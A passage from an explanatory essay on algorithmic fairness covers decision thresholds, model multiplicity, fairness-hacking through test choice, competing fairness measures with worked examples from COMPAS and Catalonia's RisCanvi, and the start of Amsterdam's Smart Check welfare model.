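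Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because developers have to make trade-offs that reflect values, sometimes with unequal effects on people's lives. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson makes a related case and adds that data alone never single out one model, so developers also rely on preferences, such as a preference for simpler models. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, distinguish epistemic values, which concern how well a model matches the world, from contextual values, which are moral, social or personal. A preference for simplicity can be either, since a simple model may predict better on new cases and a prisoner's lawyer can also read it.

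Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. On this view, a developer reports a score of 0.3 and the office weighs the consequences. This division of labour is attractive because one score may inform several decisions, and the office needs less certainty to phone someone than to stop a payment.

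Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that someone who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and could be wrong about that too. This matters in machine learning, where two equally accurate models can give the same applicant probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Many developers also do more than report a probability. COMPAS, for example, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", which already reflects a view about how much risk is acceptable.

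### Where to put the threshold

Jeffrey's division of labour works best for the threshold, where the weighing can be written down. Let p be the probability that an application contains an overpayment, c_FP the loss from a wrong flag and c_FN the loss from a missed case. Assume correct decisions carry no loss.

1. If the office flags the application, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP.
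2. If the office lets it through, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c_FN.
3. Flagging costs less when p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong flag is relative to a miss. It is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, if a miss is three times as bad as a wrong flag, and 0.75 if a wrong flag is three times as bad as a miss. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. The office's threshold of 0.7 implies that a wrong flag is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss, even if nobody there has ever said so. The common software default of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad.

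Both costs in the formula must be in the same unit, although they fall on different people. The office loses money when it misses an overpayment, and the applicant loses rent money when the office flags them wrongly. The rule also assumes that the scores are calibrated and that a wrong flag harms everyone equally, which is doubtful if some applicants have savings and others don't. Often nobody applies the rule, because staff numbers set the threshold. If investigators can check 100 files a month, the threshold is the score of the hundredth-ranked file.

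The choice of performance measure can hide the same judgement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison within five years of release. It compares RisCanvi with CatBoost, a more complex kind of model that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not return and missed 84% of those who did. The CatBoost model wrongly flagged 47% and missed 12%.

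RisCanvi has higher accuracy than the CatBoost model, at 72% against 64%, but much lower balanced accuracy, at 55% against 71%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions among people who returned to prison and the share among people who did not. Because only 29% returned, it counts each miss (a returner who was not flagged) about two and a half times as heavily as each wrong flag, while ordinary accuracy counts them equally. Based on the study's error rates, the CatBoost model does less total harm only if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong flag. Choosing a performance measure, even for technical reasons, therefore involves a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a wrong flag.

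### Which facts to use

Developers also choose which facts a model may use. RisCanvi uses 20 facts that a prisoner can't change, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 that can change, such as level of education. Singh and Castillo required their own models to treat progress in rehabilitation as lowering risk, never as raising it. A purely predictive approach would let the data determine the direction of the effect. The constraint reflects a view about what prison staff should be able to promise the people in their care.

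The most familiar choice is to remove a protected attribute, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. This often achieves little because other features carry the same information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which a model favours a group through one feature and disfavours it through another, so the overall rates come out equal. Ferrara's test measures how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the contributions differ by group. That alone doesn't establish unfairness, because the groups may differ in a feature that everyone accepts as relevant.

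Removing an attribute such as sex from a model can make its predictions worse for the people the removal is meant to protect. In Broward County, women reoffended less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Whoever builds the score must choose between treating men and women with the same record alike and giving women a more accurate score.

### What to do about blanks

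Suppose some applicants to the benefits office leave "months at current address" empty, and many of them have no fixed address. If their records are dropped, the model learns nothing from people like them. Filling the blanks with the average makes them look as settled as the average applicant. Using the blank itself as an input may improve the predictions, but it can also make homelessness a reason for suspicion.

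Singh and Castillo faced a similar problem with outcomes, because it takes five years to confirm that someone has stayed out of prison. Among people released from 2015 to 2018, they could identify those who had returned before the 2019 test year, but not those who would stay out. They kept the 1,958 known returners and left out the others, which made returners about 55% of the training data, compared with 29% of the people in the test. They report that the alternatives they tried were less accurate. But a model trained on too high a share of returners tends to overestimate risk, which probably helps to explain why the CatBoost model wrongly flagged 26% of non-returners in the training data and 47% in the test.

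### Running every version

Each of these choices may look harmless alone. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured the combined effect with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. An analyst lists every reasonable option at each step, runs all the combinations and examines the full range of results.

Their task was to predict which low-income Americans under 65 had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, including which features and racial groups to leave out, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to set the threshold. This produced 61,440 combinations. For each one, they calculated the gaps between racial groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and took the larger one. The results ran from 0, a perfect score, to 1, the worst possible.

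Two decisions accounted for most of the variation. How the researchers split the records into training and test sets explained 38% of it. The threshold explained 8% by itself and another 31% in combination with the split. Flagging a fixed 10% of people was the least fair option under one way of splitting the records and the fairest, on average, under the others. Leaving out race or sex had little effect by comparison.

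Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the test. They could compare all racial groups or just the majority with everyone else, include or exclude small groups, and use all the data or a subset such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only. These choices gave 28 ways to test each model. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across tests, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 under the original test and 0 under another. A company could therefore keep an unfair model and search for a test that makes it look fair, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

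Some of this spread is probably noise from small groups. The measure takes the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. Comparing only the majority with everyone else combined reduces the noise, but it can hide bad outcomes for a small group.

An honest developer can use the same method to report the range of scores instead of just one. They needn't analyse every combination. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of the combinations, they identified nearly the same important decisions as in the full analysis.

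### Many models, equally good

Among the 61,440 versions, predictive performance and fairness were only weakly related, and many performed about equally well but differed widely in fairness. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call this model multiplicity, which occurs when models with equivalent accuracy differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. They cite two credit models that made identical predictions, although the explanation for one pointed to gender and the explanation for the other to income and tax payments.

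Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. Two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants can disagree about as many as 200 of them, if they make their 100 mistakes on different people. An applicant whom one model rejects can then ask why the lender didn't use the other, and the lender can't justify its choice by accuracy. Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance and can defend. By their account, the legal scholar Pauline Kim concludes that nobody is entitled to a particular model among equally accurate ones, so a developer who picks the one with the smallest disparity doesn't deprive anyone of anything they were entitled to.

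It is less clear how often equally good models disagree in practice. Black and colleagues expect more accurate models to disagree more in some cases, because a complex boundary between yes and no can shift in more places. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of clinical models, found instead that when extra capacity improved accuracy, it also reduced disagreement.

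In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo collected 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a released prisoner 91% of the time, which the researchers describe as limited disagreement. However, for about 30% of the people, the prediction depended on which of the 78 models was used.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single scoring model, this reduced wrong flags from 43% to 28% of the people who stayed out, but raised misses from 17% to 31% of those who came back. The policy settles arbitrary disagreements between models by weighing the two errors differently, much as a higher threshold would. They openly defend it as a value judgement, but the defence depends on what the score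 is for, because if a high score brought help, the same principle would mean using the highest score.

### Searching for a fairer equal

If many models are equally good, a developer can train a lot of them and keep the one with the smallest disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that American firms in housing, employment and credit should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. However, a model can have a small disparity in old data by luck.

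Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a deliberately absurd rule that selects everyone with a positive label in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. No score on existing data can rule out such cases, so they say a court would have to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do as well on future applicants.

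They also ran a realistic search. They trained up to 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and then measured that version on another set. The table shows how the chosen version differs from the average version, in percentage points. Utility here is the true positive rate minus a penalty for false positives.

| Data and type of model, retrained on resampled records | Gap in selection rates | Utility |
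|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Adult income data, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Adult income data, random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| German credit data, all three types | −1.4 to −0.2 (not significant) | −0.6 to +0.3 (not significant) |

The search worked modestly on one dataset and had no clear effect on the other, which was much smaller and had little initial disparity. On the German data, the chosen model was the best of the 100 about 1% of the time, roughly what random selection would achieve. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a firm for rejecting a model that later proves fairer, because a firm that searches honestly will often reject such a model.

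The Catalan study shows the same problem from another side. These are the largest gaps between any two groups, in percentage points:

| | False positive gap, training data | False positive gap, new data | False negative gap, training data | False negative gap, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, no fairness search | 30.1 | 2.5 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| Lowest score from the 78 fairer models | 14.2 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |

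The search appears to have halved the gaps in the training data. Among people released later, the ordinary scoring model's gaps were already small, leaving little for the search to improve.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when a firm may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The firm states what it costs to train another model and what a given reduction in disparity is worth, and it stops when the likely gain no longer covers the cost. The method puts an upper limit on that gain after each new model. An outsider can also infer from when a firm stopped how much it valued reducing disparity, just as a decision threshold reveals how a firm weighs false positives against false negatives.

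On public data about income, employment and mortgages, Hays and colleagues often found that disparity varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Training each model cost a small fraction of a cent. But they drew samples of only 3,000 records, and lenders may have millions, so lenders' models would probably vary less, leaving less room to reduce disparity.

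Jain, Wang and colleagues, in *Allocation Multiplicity*, are more sceptical about what such searches can achieve when an institution has a fixed number of places to give out. In their health-care case, part of the problem was that every equally good model rated some of the same qualified people as risky, so choosing a different one of those models would not have helped them.

### Changing the model on purpose

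Instead of hoping to find a fairer model, developers can build fairness into the process at three points.

Before training a model, developers can change the data, for example by reweighting it so that some records count more than others, as Amsterdam tried with a welfare-fraud model. In the benefits office's 1,000 old applications, 60 of the 400 from people born abroad had an overpayment, as did 40 of the 600 from people born in the country. If each of the 60 counts as two-thirds of a record and each of the 40 as one and a half, the totals become 40 and 60, or 10% of each group. The other records also need small adjustments. In the reweighted data, birthplace and overpayment are no longer linked. Whether this corrects or distorts the records depends on whether the original gap came from whom investigators chose to check.

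Fitting a model usually means making its error as small as possible, but developers can change that goal during training. They can add a penalty and minimise error + λ × gap, where λ is a number they choose. If λ is 0.5, a one-point rise in error offsets a two-point fall in the gap. Singh and Castillo used a variant that made the gap as small as possible while keeping the error within 1 to 5 points of the best model's. Either way, someone has to decide how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap.

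After training, developers can change the decisions without changing the model, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. This works even on software they can't retrain, but it requires knowing each person's group when making the decision.

All three methods can produce an equality that helps nobody. The benefits office's model wrongly flagged 15.9% of innocent applicants born abroad, but 6.4% of those born in the country (36 of 560). The office could equalise these rates by wrongly flagging another 53 people born in the country. This would close the gap in the audit without helping anyone born abroad.

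Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many current fairness measures lead to it, either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off groups down. They trace the problem to measures that record only how performance is distributed between groups. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers end up treating equality as the whole aim without having argued for it. They propose judging systems by the harm they do instead. For the office, that could mean a limit on wrong flags in every group, which it could meet only by wrongly flagging fewer people born abroad. Baumann (2025) also identifies cases in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

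The objection has less force when places are scarce. If a hospital programme with 100 places gives one to a sicker patient, another patient loses it, but the sicker patient gains. Nobody gains in this way from the office's 53 extra investigations. A stricter definition of a fairer alternative can exclude such cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which provides a statistical test for whether a fairer alternative exists, requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups.

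### When does fairness really cost accuracy?

Many researchers and companies describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off, and at some point one is mathematically unavoidable. For example, if 500 people in one group of 1,000 and 200 in another group of 1,000 have a positive label, a perfect model flags 500 and 200. Flagging equal numbers requires at least 300 wrong decisions, whether the model wrongly flags people in the second group, misses people in the first, or does some of each. Accuracy can therefore be at most 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%.

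Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A firm whose model is less accurate than the limit can't cite it to justify flagging groups unequally. If such a model is 72% accurate, for example, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and flags both groups equally. They found that the limit matters only at very high, often unrealistic, levels of accuracy. But like the search for fair lists by Bell and colleagues, the proof relies on knowing everyone's true outcomes. It shows that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but not that anyone can avoid it with the features available.

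*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a workshop draft, disputes the idea on different grounds, arguing that if the target is a poor proxy, a correction can lower measured accuracy while improving the decisions. In the earlier example of unequal policing, a model flagged exactly the 400 offenders among 2,000 people, but police had arrested only 150 of them. Measured against arrests, this model is 87.5% accurate, while a model that flags nobody is 92.5% accurate.

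Cofone also argues that fairness can't conflict with accuracy when the fairness measure itself compares error rates. This is less convincing, because error rates can be equal without being low, as the office's 53 extra wrong flags show.

Before accepting that fairness reduces accuracy, an institution should check whether its target is sound and whether anyone has looked for a fairer alternative that is equally accurate. Sometimes the trade-off will remain after both checks. Suppose a blood test for an infection is 99% accurate, and half of one group has the infection but only a fifth of the other. Giving both groups the same share of positive results would mean telling many healthy people that they are ill, or many ill people that they are healthy. Few patients in either group would want equal rates at the expense of a correct diagnosis.

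## What does a measured disparity show about fairness?

The two groups in the blood-test example get different shares of positive results, but nobody would call the test unfair for that reason. Equal shares would matter more if a positive result brought a benefit, such as a job interview. Fairness is a construct, like health need, and each measure of it is a proxy for something people value. A gap in a measure is evidence of unfairness only if the measure is a good proxy.

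### What each measure stands in for

| Measure | Value it can stand for | When it does | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal access to something good | The groups have equal claims to it | An employer interviews 10% of each sex, but picks the men on merit and the women by lot |
| Error-rate balance | Equal protection from mistakes for people who acted alike | Labels are right, mistakes cost each group the same, and risk is spread similarly within the groups | A court applies one standard to everyone and still gets unequal rates |
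| Predictive parity | A flag is equally good evidence in each group | Labels are right, and a flag leads to the same action | Police catch fewer offenders in one group, so correct flags look unreliable there |
| Calibration | A score is equally good evidence in each group | The score uses the relevant facts, and the auditor tests the groups that matter | A bank scores people only by neighbourhood |
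| Equal ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate | The institution weighs the two kinds of mistake alike for each group | The evidence is similarly strong in each group | Police arrest one group at random and the other on good evidence |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar treatment | Somebody can defend a measure of similarity | The measure treats frequent house moves as suspicious |
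| One risk threshold for all | Everyone faces the same standard | Risk estimates are right, and a mistake harms everyone equally | A delayed payment costs one person some interest and another their home |

Some of these conditions follow from formal results. Baumann starts from how much a decision benefits or harms people, and works out when equal average benefit matches one of the standard fairness measures. It matches error-rate balance when comparing people with the same outcome, if a given decision is worth the same to members of both groups. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025), demographic parity is the same as equal happiness when happiness depends only on the decision, not on whether it was correct. That assumption suits a job interview better than a loan, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused.

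### Disputes about what fairness means

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People keep arguing about what these concepts properly mean because each side has good reasons, not because anyone is confused. Jacobs and Wallach hold that fairness is one of these concepts, and that many disputes over formulas are really about what fairness means.

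Other disputes are about measurement. Suppose two auditors agree that honest applicants from every group should run the same risk of losing a payment, but one counts all flags and the other counts only flags that stopped a payment. Because they agree on what is fair, the payment records can show whose count fits that idea better. Records could not have settled the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, because ProPublica wanted Black and white defendants to suffer comparable errors, while Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for both. Jacobs and Wallach object that arguing about this in mathematical terms hides a choice between values from the people it affects most.

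People's positions also influence which measure matters to them. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker. Error-rate balance may matter more to applicants, particularly when they can change their own outcomes, for instance by learning a skill. Some ideas of fairness don't correspond to any gap between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite the philosopher Richard Arneson's four accounts of equal opportunity, and think parity-based measures could capture one or two of them at most.

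Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, also argue that disciplines often use the word "fairness" for very different concepts. They attribute some of the rancour over COMPAS to people not making clear how they were assessing fairness. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The human-science papers tied fairness to history, structural inequality and power. The comparison may overstate the difference between the two fields, because one criterion for choosing the human-science papers was criticism of engineers' approaches.

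### Treating similar people similarly

The employer who interviews 10% of each sex passes a group test while treating individual women badly. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) is person x's chances of each possible decision, D is the distance between two people's sets of chances, and d is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If d is 0.1, two applicants' chances of an investigation can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A strict threshold can't satisfy this condition. At the benefits office, an applicant who scores 0.71 is certain to be investigated and one who scores 0.69 is certain not to be, although they may be almost identical. The office would have to raise the chance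 of an investigation gradually as scores rise, which means deciding some cases by a weighted lottery.

The formula doesn't determine d, and choosing d is most of the moral question. Suppose two applicants have the same income and household size, but one has moved house four times this year. If d counts moves, the formula allows the office to investigate that applicant far more often than the other, but if d ignores them, the office must treat the two alike. Dwork and colleagues suggested that d might reflect the best approximation society has agreed on. Jacobs and Wallach reply that similarity is itself essentially contested, so this suggestion leaves the hardest part unresolved.

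In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman raises another objection, that individual fairness can express the idea that institutions should treat people rationally, but not that they should treat people as equals. For example, an office could define the distance d so that everyone born abroad is far from everyone born in the country, and then treat the two groups differently without breaking the rule.

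### One threshold, different error rates

Two people could be considered alike if they pose the same risk. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend a version of this view in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They usually favor estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everyone. Even with perfect estimates, this generally produces unequal error rates, because the rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

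In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and every defendant has either a 10% or a 50% risk of committing a violent crime if released. The court knows each defendant's risk and detains everyone whose risk is above 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10%, released | 500 | 800 |
| Risk of 50%, detained | 500 | 200 |
| Would commit a violent crime | 300 | 180 |
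| Wrongly detained, among those who would not | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| Wrongly released, among those who would | 50 of 300 (17%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |

The court treats any two people with the same risk identically, yet its false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B. It could lower A's rate to B's by detaining only about 171 of A's 500 high-risk defendants. It would then release the other 329 or so while detaining everyone in group B with the same risk.

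An auditor has to look at people at the margin, just above or below the threshold, to learn whether two groups face the same standard. An error rate also counts everyone far from the margin. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk and supposed that a court would detain anyone above 25%, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates was to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. The court would then jail some white defendants who posed too little risk to justify it and release some dangerous Black defendants, whose victims would often be Black.

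A higher false positive rate doesn't show that the model has worse information about a group. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's analysis, the risk estimates were slightly more accurate at ranking Black defendants than at ranking white defendants, at 0.76 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then deliberately made the estimates for Black defendants less accurate by giving low-risk and high-risk people the average of their scores. The two groups' false positive rates became equal when ranking accuracy for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57. By then, the Black defendants above the threshold were there because of bad luck rather than because they were the most dangerous.

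A group's false positive rate can fall even when its situation gets worse. Suppose police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, which brings 300 more low-risk defendants to court. The judge releases them all, and 270 of them would commit no violent crime. Group A's false positive rate falls from 36% to 26% (250 of 970), although the same 250 people are still wrongly detained and 300 more have been arrested.

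The single threshold also has weaknesses, because it relies on sound labels and treats a mistake as equally harmful to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds could be justified if detaining Black defendants did more social harm. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, so that "bias" means a departure from maximum profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both across and within groups. For example, a lender could apply the same profitable threshold to everyone and still leave a poor group poorer.

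### People, coins and rooms

Even if fairness is contested, an argument could still rule out a measure of it. People who disagree about democracy can agree that a rigged election isn't democratic, and the philosopher Brian Hedden looked for an equally clear case of fair prediction. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is then randomly sent to room A or room B. The predictor reports the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The room doesn't affect the prediction, and no other method could be expected to do as well. The example assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

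| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predicted tails, among heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

This predictor fails ten of the eleven measures Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because every coin there has a nearly even chance of landing heads. It satisfies only calibration within groups, so Hedden concludes that none of the other ten measures is necessary for fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) agrees about two of the ten, arguing that equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure.

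Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unjust decision. He also accepts that failing one of the ten measures may be some evidence of unfairness, and that an institution sometimes has good reason to change or drop a fair algorithm that harms a disadvantaged group. Where possible, though, he would keep the algorithm and address the harm another way. For example, if a congestion charge burdens poor drivers most, a government can keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners.

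### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (2022) replies that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, whereas a benefits model scores an applicant using the records of other people who resemble her. When those records contain little useful information, her score ends up near the average. If an office keeps poorer records on people born abroad, it has in effect put them in room B and caused the additional mistakes they suffer. Hedden's example rules this out by assigning the coins at random, so it shows that unequal error rates can be innocent but not how often they are.

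Other critics question calibration, the one measure that survived. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common claim that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups, because everybody belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for women and for tenants without being calibrated for women who rent. If an auditor keeps dividing the groups until each contains one person, the share with a positive label is always 0 or 1, so only a perfect predictor passes. Hedden requires calibration only for "relevant" groups, which makes the requirement achievable, but somebody has to decide which groups are relevant.

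*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that unequal calibration is unfair in some situations and not in others, so a single example can't establish a general rule. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary hiring people don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. Hellman describes a mostly multiple-choice exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, so the same grade means something different for a man and a woman. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on whether it gives them lower or higher grades than they deserve.

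Even so, poor calibration has a practical cost, and auditors can measure its size. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines miscalibration at a score z as

δ_C(z) = E[Y | Z = z, G = 1] − E[Y | Z = z, G = 0],

the difference between two groups in the share of people with that score who have a positive label. In Broward County, more than 60% of men with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with less than 50% of women, so the gap at that score is over 10 points. A judge who notices this has an incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

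### Hellman's case for error ratios

Hellman thinks that Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things. The reliability of a flag bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it can indicate how an institution weighs the two mistakes. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. It would be unacceptable for a court to use the airport's balance for Black defendants and the usual one for white defendants.

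By ProPublica's counts, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman concedes that this difference may not reflect a double standard, although it looks like one. In the invented court above, everyone faces the same threshold, yet the ratio is 2.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to look further. They are a reason to spend money on checking whether the base rates are accurate, and to ask whether even an accurate prediction would compound an earlier injustice. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it makes them suffer again for what somebody else did. The coin example doesn't refute her, because she never claims that equal ratios are necessary for fairness.

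The legal scholar Aziz Huq instead asks whether a risk score does a minority group more good than harm. Much violent crime happens within racial groups, so Black residents may gain safety from a score that wrongly flags some Black defendants. Hellman answers with the example of another exam, which often gives well-prepared men low grades. Less-prepared men who never took the exam may benefit from weaker competition for jobs, but this doesn't make it fair to the men who did. Her reply is convincing about the people who receive a score, but a legislature deciding whether courts should use scores at all still has to consider the victims of crime.

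### Redlining with a calibrated score

A system can also pass a fairness test and still treat people unfairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could do this by ignoring income and credit history and scoring applicants only by where they live. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods.

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, with 1,000 loan applicants each. Safe applicants have a 10% risk of default and risky ones 50%. In South, half of the applicants are safe, so the average risk is 30%. In North, nine-tenths are safe, so the average is 14%. Within each district, these shares are the same for Black and white applicants, but 800 of the applicants in South are Black, compared with 200 in North. The bank uses the district's average risk as each applicant's score and lends to those who score below 20%.

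| | Black applicants (1,000) | White applicants (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (all of North) | 200 | 800 |
| Safe but refused | 400 | 100 |
| Risky but accepted | 20 | 80 |
| Accepted if the bank identified every safe applicant | 580 | 820 |

The score is perfectly calibrated. Black and white applicants who score 30% default equally often, as do those who score 14%. Yet the bank turns away 400 safe Black applicants and only 100 safe white ones. It loses good customers, so it can't defend the policy as sound business. A careless developer could produce the same result by leaving out useful facts, without meaning to discriminate. The calibration test can't detect the omission, but an auditor can by adding the missing facts and checking whose estimated risk changes.

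Broad risk categories can also hide discrimination. Suppose a vendor labels defendants "high risk" if their risk exceeds 40% in one group and 50% in another, and the average risk among people with the label is 60% in both groups. The label is equally reliable for each group. But if courts detain everyone with the label, they will detain a defendant with a 45% risk only if that person is in the first group.

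### What a gap is good for

A disparity is a reason to investigate, and how strong a reason depends on how often a fair system would show the same gap. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor believes one system in five is unfair, and that 90% of unfair systems show a gap of a certain size. If the groups' risks differ so much that 80% of fair systems also show that gap, finding it raises the probability of unfairness only from 20% to 22%. If the groups' risks are similar and only 10% of fair systems show it, the probability rises to 69%. Hedden also says that the strength of the evidence depends on base rates and on the mix of clear and unclear cases. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) applies similar reasoning to criminal trials, where a higher rate of false convictions for one race is a sign of unfairness unless there is a race-neutral explanation.

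At the benefits office, recorded overpayments were more common among applicants born abroad, so a single threshold could have produced much of the gap in wrong flags (15.9% against 6.4%). An auditor can also compare the two groups among people who scored just above 0.7. If a smaller share of those born abroad had been overpaid, the score overstates their risk, and the office is in effect holding them to a stricter standard. This check depends on the labels, so the auditor also needs to know whether investigators searched equally hard in both groups. Retraining the model with information it doesn't currently use would show whether some safe applicants look risky only because the office knows too little about them.

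Even if the auditor finds nothing wrong, the office still investigates honest applicants born abroad two and a half times as often. It could lighten that burden by continuing to pay the benefit while it checks the claim.

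## What happens to a fairness test once the model is in use?

The benefits office can run every check described so far on old applications, before it uses its model on anyone. Once the model is in use, new people apply, staff decide what to do about flagged applications, and their decisions change the applicants' lives and the office's records. The best-documented case is Amsterdam, which tested a welfare model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and let journalists examine the results.

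### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and, if it looks suspicious, passes it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first reading. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

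The developers took most of the precautions that experts recommend. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature contributes to a score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city also consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and both approved.

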